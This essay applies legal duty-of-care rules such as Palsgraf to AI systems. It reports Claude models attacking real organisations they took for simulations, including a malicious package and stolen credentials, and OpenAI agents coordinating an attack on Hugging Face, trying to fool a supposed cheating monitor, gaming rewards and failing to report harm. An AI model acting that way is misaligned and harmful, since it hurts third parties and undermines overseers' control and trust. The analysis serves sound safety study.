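The choice can still change what people do in a few situations. A guard who owes care to everyone has to add up the tiny risks to a crowd of bystanders, but he can ignore them if he owes care only to people in noticeable danger. A guard who answers only for dangers he has noticed also has less reason to look around. And if he thinks he wronged only the man with the parcel, he may not check whether anyone else was hurt.

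These differences matter more for AI systems than for railroad guards. A guard helps a few late passengers a day, but copies of one model might handle 100 million requests a day. If each request had a one-in-ten-million chance of injuring someone, the model would injure about ten people a day without ever doing anything that looked dangerous. An AI system can also search for possible victims much faster than a person can, and there may be no other witness to what it did.

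### Four possible rules

Developers could limit a system's duty of care in at least four ways:

- Under an own-prediction rule, the system owes care only to people it predicts its act will endanger.
- Under a careful-human rule, it owes care to people whom a careful human in its position would have seen as endangered.
- Under a duty to the world, it owes care to everyone, and causation limits afterwards what it or its developer answers for.
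- Under a weighing rule, it considers everyone, and gives each possible harm a weight that depends on its probability and severity.

Cardozo's test is close to the careful-human rule. Andrews's duty to the world is incomplete as a guide to action. It forbids unreasonable danger to anyone, but a system would need the careful-human rule or the weighing rule to decide which dangers are unreasonable. The duty to the world makes a difference mostly after harm has occurred.

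### The parcel

Suppose an AI system operates a mechanical arm at East New York station, and a man carrying a parcel wrapped in newspaper jumps for a moving train. All four rules require the system to take care not to harm the man, and if it does, it will probably protect Palsgraf as well.

The rules give different results if the system knows more than a guard would. If it has a sensor that detects traces of gunpowder, it owes care to everyone within range of an explosion, including Palsgraf, under the own-prediction rule. Under a literal careful-human rule it does not, because a careful human would have seen only newspaper. The law avoids this absurd result by taking account of what a defendant actually knew, as it did when a council knew that one of its mechanics had only one good eye. A sensible careful-human rule should therefore cover anyone whom either a careful human or the system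 itself would have seen to be at risk.

In that form, the human standard is a minimum. It applies even to a system that is worse than people at noticing danger, just as English law holds a learner driver to the standard of a competent one.

The weighing rule might protect Palsgraf even without the sensor. If one in a million parcels wrapped in newspaper contained explosives, and an explosion would do $1 million of injury, the expected loss would be $1 per parcel, which alone would justify a 60-cent precaution. But if the true rate were one in ten million, the expected loss would be 10 cents and would not justify it. Nobody in 1924 knew how many parcels contained explosives, so a system applying this rule might calculate a precise answer from a number that was mostly a guess.

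### Real targets that a model took for simulations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described how its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained access to a real organisation.

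The evidence about what the models took their targets to be comes from the reasoning they wrote as they worked, which may not fully explain their behaviour. Three models were involved, and they responded differently.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but did not stop. In two of them, it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise.

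An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. For most of the run, it reasoned as if everything it reached were simulated. When it found evidence that the company had no connection to the exercise, it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, expecting a fictional company to install it. Early in the run, it noted in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, and called that "NOT okay". It then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems around it gave the year as 2026. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. According to Anthropic,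 the model did not know this company existed when it published the package.

This case resembles *Palsgraf* in that something meant for somebody else injured a stranger. But in *Palsgraf* the newspaper wrapping hid the parcel's danger, whereas Mythos 5 had designed its package to be dangerous to whoever installed it. "Whoever installs this" includes the security company without naming it, just as "whoever drinks this" was enough for the ginger beer manufacturer to owe a duty in *Donoghue*. The model's mistake was about whether any real person or company was there to be hurt.

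The own-prediction rule handles this case very badly. A system that mistakenly believes its target is simulated predicts no victims, so under the rule it owes nobody any care, and the rule excuses it more fully the more confident it is in that mistake.

Under the careful-human rule, a person could have been excused for starting the attack but probably not for publishing the package. Anthropic considers the models' initial belief arguably reasonable, since they had been told in the prompt that there was no internet access, and test environments often contain realistic details. A careful person might have been fooled too. But Anthropic also thinks the lengths Mythos 5 went to in order to publish the package would probably have alerted a human, and it faults that conduct whatever the model believed.

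A careful person's foresight also changes with experience. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, wrote after Anthropic's disclosure that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". Anyone who has read about these incidents now has more reason to check that a test environment is really sealed.

The weighing rule has the advantage that the system need not decide whether the target is real. It only has to estimate the probability, p. Suppose that finishing the exercise is worth $100 if the target is simulated, and that attacking does $1 million of harm if it is real. The system should stop if

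p × $1,000,000 > (1 − p) × $100,

which is true whenever p is above about one in 10,000. Being 99% sure of a simulation is nowhere near enough. Unfortunately, the formula helps only a system that keeps some doubt. A system that treats the calendar as proof of a simulation sets p at zero and goes ahead.

For an act as dangerous as releasing malicious software, a fixed rule is probably safer. A developer could forbid the model to publish such software on anything that looks like a public registry unless the testers have specifically authorised it. The rule would apply even if the model concluded that the registry was simulated. Testers do need models to attack simulated targets to learn what the models are capable of, and a model that stopped whenever it had doubts would be difficult to test. But asking the testers would disrupt the exercise much less than abandoning it. Anthropic thinks its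 models would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had made clear which systems were in scope.

Only the newest of the three models stopped. Anthropic thinks this is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns against relying on the pattern because the models were in different scenarios and nobody designed the incidents as an experiment.

### Agents that knew they were out of bounds

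The same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research access to the agents' transcripts, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what they found. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received exercises that were impossible to solve as intended. Most seem to have hoped to learn from Hugging Face's systems how the program that scored them worked.

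There is little sign that these agents mistook Hugging Face for part of the exercise. METR used automated classifiers on samples of 10 to 30 transcripts to check whether the agents understood that they were doing something unintended. It found that they often wrote as much, and it saw no agent conclude that the attack was an intended part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's infrastructure). Knowing that the attack was unintended is not quite the same as believing that the target was real, but some remarks imply both, including one agent's reference to a "massive real HF security breach".

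This evidence is limited because the samples were small and the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI systems that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that any removals important to the conclusions are noted there.

Some agents held back. One decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. METR found that ethical doubts rarely limited what the agents did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were attacking anyway.

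None of the four rules would have excused these agents, since Hugging Face was a foreseeable victim on any definition. A better definition would not have stopped them either, because a rule about who is owed care can only affect a system inclined to follow it. OpenAI's own technical report suggests that training had weakened that inclination. OpenAI found that the main model involved had been rewarded in training for completing tasks by probing systems it was not supposed to touch, and that this behaviour had become more common over one training run. It also blamed the impossible exercises, the models' persistence and messages from other agents.

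### Harm spread over millions

Imagine an AI system that controls the gas boilers in 20 million homes. A more efficient setting would raise each household's yearly chance of a fatal carbon monoxide leak by one in ten million, so we should expect two extra deaths a year.

The own-prediction rule gives different results depending on how many households the system considers at once. The system predicts no deaths in any single household but two deaths across all 20 million. The system or its designer could therefore get permission to use the setting by making the predictions one household at a time.

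The careful-human rule raises a similar problem about which human to imagine. An engineer who visits one home would notice nothing wrong, while an engineer with safety figures for all the homes might foresee the two deaths. The second engineer is the fairer comparison because the system controls every boiler.

A duty to the world covers every household, but using causation to limit responsibility afterwards works poorly here. Suppose 200 people a year already die from such leaks. With the new setting 202 die, and nobody can tell which two would have lived without it. Each bereaved family can show only about a 1% chance that the setting caused the death, and courts usually require proof that it more likely than not did, so every family would probably lose. A system that avoided only the harms it would later be held responsible for would therefore have no reason to leave the boilers alone.

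The weighing rule does better, since it adds up the risks without needing to identify the victims. If we value each death at $10 million, two expected deaths a year are a loss of $20 million. The setting is not worth using if it saves each household 50 cents a year, or $10 million in all. It is worth using if it saves each household $2, or $40 million, even though two people a year would then die so that everyone else could pay slightly less for gas.

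That trade is uncomfortable for the same reasons as the act with 80 expected deaths. A more specific worry is that an AI system might make the trade without telling anyone. People would then have no chance to challenge the boiler setting, as they could with a published safety standard.

### One known person at slight risk

Suppose a system manages an apartment building and is about to run a routine cleaning cycle. The fumes would give one tenant with severe asthma a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal attack. She registered her condition with the building, so the system has a record of it.

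With the same $10 million figure, the expected loss is $10. The weighing rule requires the system to phone her first if the call costs 50 cents, but doesn't require it to postpone the cleaning if that costs $500. A careful human who knew about her asthma would probably do the same without calculating.

The own-prediction rule needs a probability threshold to determine whether the system owes her care. If a danger had to reach one in 100,000 before it counted, the system could run the cycle without even calling. If any danger counted, the system would owe care to almost everyone it could name, much as in the paralysis argument.

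A person's life should count the same whether or not the system knows her name. But some precautions are easier to take for a known person, because the system can warn her, ask what she would prefer, or wait until she has gone out. This is a good reason to do more for her than for a stranger at the same risk, and the weighing rule can account for it through the burden of the precaution.

The weighing rule goes wrong if we change the numbers. Suppose an action would save 20 million people one cent each, or $200,000 in total, but would give the same tenant a 1% chance of dying. Her expected loss is $100,000, so the rule permits the action. Hardly anyone would think it acceptable to expose her to that risk so that other people could each save a cent. A restriction like Francis's, under which trivial benefits cannot add up to outweigh a death, would prevent this. Any system whose decisions affect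 millions of people seems to need some such restriction, because enough tiny benefits could otherwise justify almost anything.

In the Hugging Face incident, an agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and asked the other agents whether it should. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, an attempt to manipulate someone into giving access. METR thinks this second agent probably took part in the attack on the company. The agent may have given more consideration to an identifiable person than to the company's many customers, or it may just have learned to avoid social engineering.

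The table assumes that the careful-human rule also covers dangers the system itself has noticed.

| Rule | The parcel | A real target taken for a simulation | Harm spread over millions | One known person at slight risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own prediction | Care for the man only | No care owed, because the system predicts no victim | Depends on whether it predicts for each household or for all of them | Depends on an arbitrary threshold |
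| Careful human | Care for the man only | Care owed once a human would have become suspicious | Works if the human has the figures for everyone | Works well |
| Duty to the world | Care for the man, which also protects Palsgraf | The victim is wronged, but the system learns this too late | Responsibility disappears because nobody can prove causation | Needs another rule to say how much care is reasonable |
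| Weighing | Might count Palsgraf, using a very uncertain number | Works only if the system keeps some doubt | Works, but allows deaths for small savings | Works, unless trivial benefits to others can outweigh a serious risk |

### The reward for not looking

Another defect of the own-prediction rule is that it gives a system a reason to stay ignorant. Suppose an agent has a task worth $100 that involves attacking a computer, and there is a 5% chance that the computer belongs to a real company. If the agent checks first, it will have to abandon the task when the company is real, so its expected gain falls to $95, minus the cost of checking. If it assumes without checking that the computer is simulated, it predicts no victim and keeps the full $100.

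The weighing rule reverses the incentive. If attacking a real company would do $10,000 of harm, going ahead without checking has an expected cost of $500, five times what the task is worth, so a check that costs a few dollars is clearly worthwhile. The careful-human rule also favors checking, because a careful person would check before doing something that might be a crime.

Developers train models partly by rewarding completed tasks. If a model may attack whenever it concludes that nobody real is involved, runs that reach this conclusion will tend to complete more tasks and earn more reward than runs that don't. Training could gradually make the conclusion more common, even if nobody intends this and the model never thinks about the incentive.

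The 2026 incidents do not show that this has happened. Mythos 5 reasoned its way to a conclusion that let it continue, but Anthropic saw no sign that any of its models was pursuing a goal of its own, and a model can reach a convenient conclusion through an honest mistake. OpenAI's findings about training are more worrying because they show rewards reinforcing a related kind of behaviour. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden software library found a way to copy the original and received a reward for it.

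A duty to look also needs a limit, or a system could spend all its time investigating strangers. Frick's remark about expensive tests suggests that the limit should depend on how much money or effort it takes to find out. A system may not have to trace everyone who might one day use a piece of code, but it should find out who owns a computer before breaking into it. Looking can itself cause harm if it means collecting private information about people. The system in the apartment building should use the medical details the tenant gave it, but not read her messages to find out whether she has other illnesses.

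### What the developers' documents require

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, does not limit Claude's concern to people it can identify. When a business that uses Claude gives an instruction that conflicts with what a user wants, Claude should generally follow the business, but not if doing so means "causing significant harm to third parties". In deciding whether to avoid a possible harm, Claude must "weigh the benefits and costs and make a judgment call".

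Claude's rule against harm mostly requires weighing how probable and how severe a harm is. Anthropic does not want Claude to refuse a reasonable request by "citing possible but highly unlikely harms". But it also does not want Claude to give real help with making biological weapons, even to someone who is probably a legitimate researcher, because so many people could die that even a small chance of helping a malicious person is too great a risk. "Highly unlikely" is still hard to apply, since a harm that is highly unlikely in one conversation may be almost certain across 100 million of them.

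Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to fixed rules, but it has also given Claude a few hard constraints that Claude does not weigh against other considerations. When it announced the constitution, Anthropic explained that one of these is never to give significant help to a bioweapons attack. It acknowledges that clear rules are more predictable and make it harder to manipulate a model into behaving badly.

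The Mythos 5 incident illustrates that last advantage. A false statement in the model's prompt changed its estimate of the harm, though nobody set out to deceive it. Somebody who wanted to misuse a model could make the same statement deliberately. The safety of a system that weighs harms by their probability depends on how reliable its source for those probabilities is, so it makes sense to exempt the most dangerous acts from weighing.

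OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. One general goal in its 2025 versions was to prevent OpenAI's models from seriously harming users or others, with no requirement that a model be able to identify those others. OpenAI also wanted models acting on someone's behalf to minimise side effects that the person would not approve of. That protects strangers only indirectly, because the person may not care what happens to them, so their protection depends mostly on the general goal.

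Neither company's approach closely resembles Cardozo's limit. But as the attack on Hugging Face showed, a developer can write a sensible rule that its models don't reliably follow. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. The surrounding controls may therefore matter at least as much as the wording of the rule.

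### Whether AI systems can foresee their victims

The own-prediction rule might seem less dangerous if AI systems were excellent forecasters, since they would rarely fail to predict a victim. Researchers have mostly tested AI forecasting on public events such as elections, economic figures and conflicts. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, reported that superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, were still more accurate than the best language model it had tested. It projected that models might catch up around the end of 2026. Models have improved a lot since the report, so the gap may already be smaller or gone.

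Even a system that beat every human on forecasting tests might be bad at foreseeing victims. The tests supply the questions, but a system about to act has to think of them itself. Nobody would have thought to ask whether a weighing scale at the other end of a platform was about to fall on a housekeeper. Public events also get plenty of news coverage, while most possible victims are private people about whom the system knows nothing. The tests also don't measure how well a forecaster predicts the effects of its own next act.

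The usual scoring method also gives forecasters little penalty for ignoring rare disasters. Many tests use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If an event has a true probability of p, a forecaster who says p has an expected score of p(1 − p), and one who says zero has an expected score of p, which is worse by only p². Ignoring a one-in-a-thousand danger therefore worsens the expected score by one millionth of a point, while good forecasters typically differ by hundredths of a point. A system could rank first even if it treated every small chance of killing someone as zero.

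Forecasters also learn from their mistakes because they find out what happened, but harm to strangers often goes unnoticed. When Anthropic contacted two of the three organisations that its models had broken into, neither had detected the activity.

The Hugging Face transcripts give more direct but less systematic evidence. The agents were convinced that a program would read their transcripts to check for cheating, and they put enormous effort into deceiving it, but according to METR no such check existed. Some also predicted, on very little evidence, when their computers would next reset, and were wrong. Mythos 5 correctly described what its package would do on the real internet but was wrong about whether it was on the real internet. In these cases the systems were worst at understanding their own situation, which tournaments about public events hardly test.

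### After an unforeseen injury

A system that injures someone it did not foresee may be the only one that knows about the injury. If its rule against harm covers only the people it foresaw, it has no duty to do anything about the injury, even though telling someone might take almost no effort and prevent much more harm. For example, a company can replace stolen credentials only if it knows they were stolen.

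The OpenAI agents did very badly in this respect. METR searched all its transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to what the agents were doing, and none of those agents tried. One agent noticed exposed credentials but decided that reporting them was not its task. Others saw no way to reach a human and did not look for one.

This duty to warn should apply whatever limit a developer puts on the care a system must take before it acts. Philosophers disagree about whether someone owes an apology or compensation to a victim nobody could have foreseen, but a warning is much easier to justify. Once the system has discovered the injury, further harm to the victim is foreseeable, so even Cardozo's rule would cover her. The system should normally stop and tell the people supervising it, who can check the facts and contact her. A system that contacted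 strangers by itself might alarm them unnecessarily or expose private information, particularly if it was wrong about what it had done. Developers therefore need to give their systems an easy way to report harm and avoid training them in ways that reward silence more than reporting.
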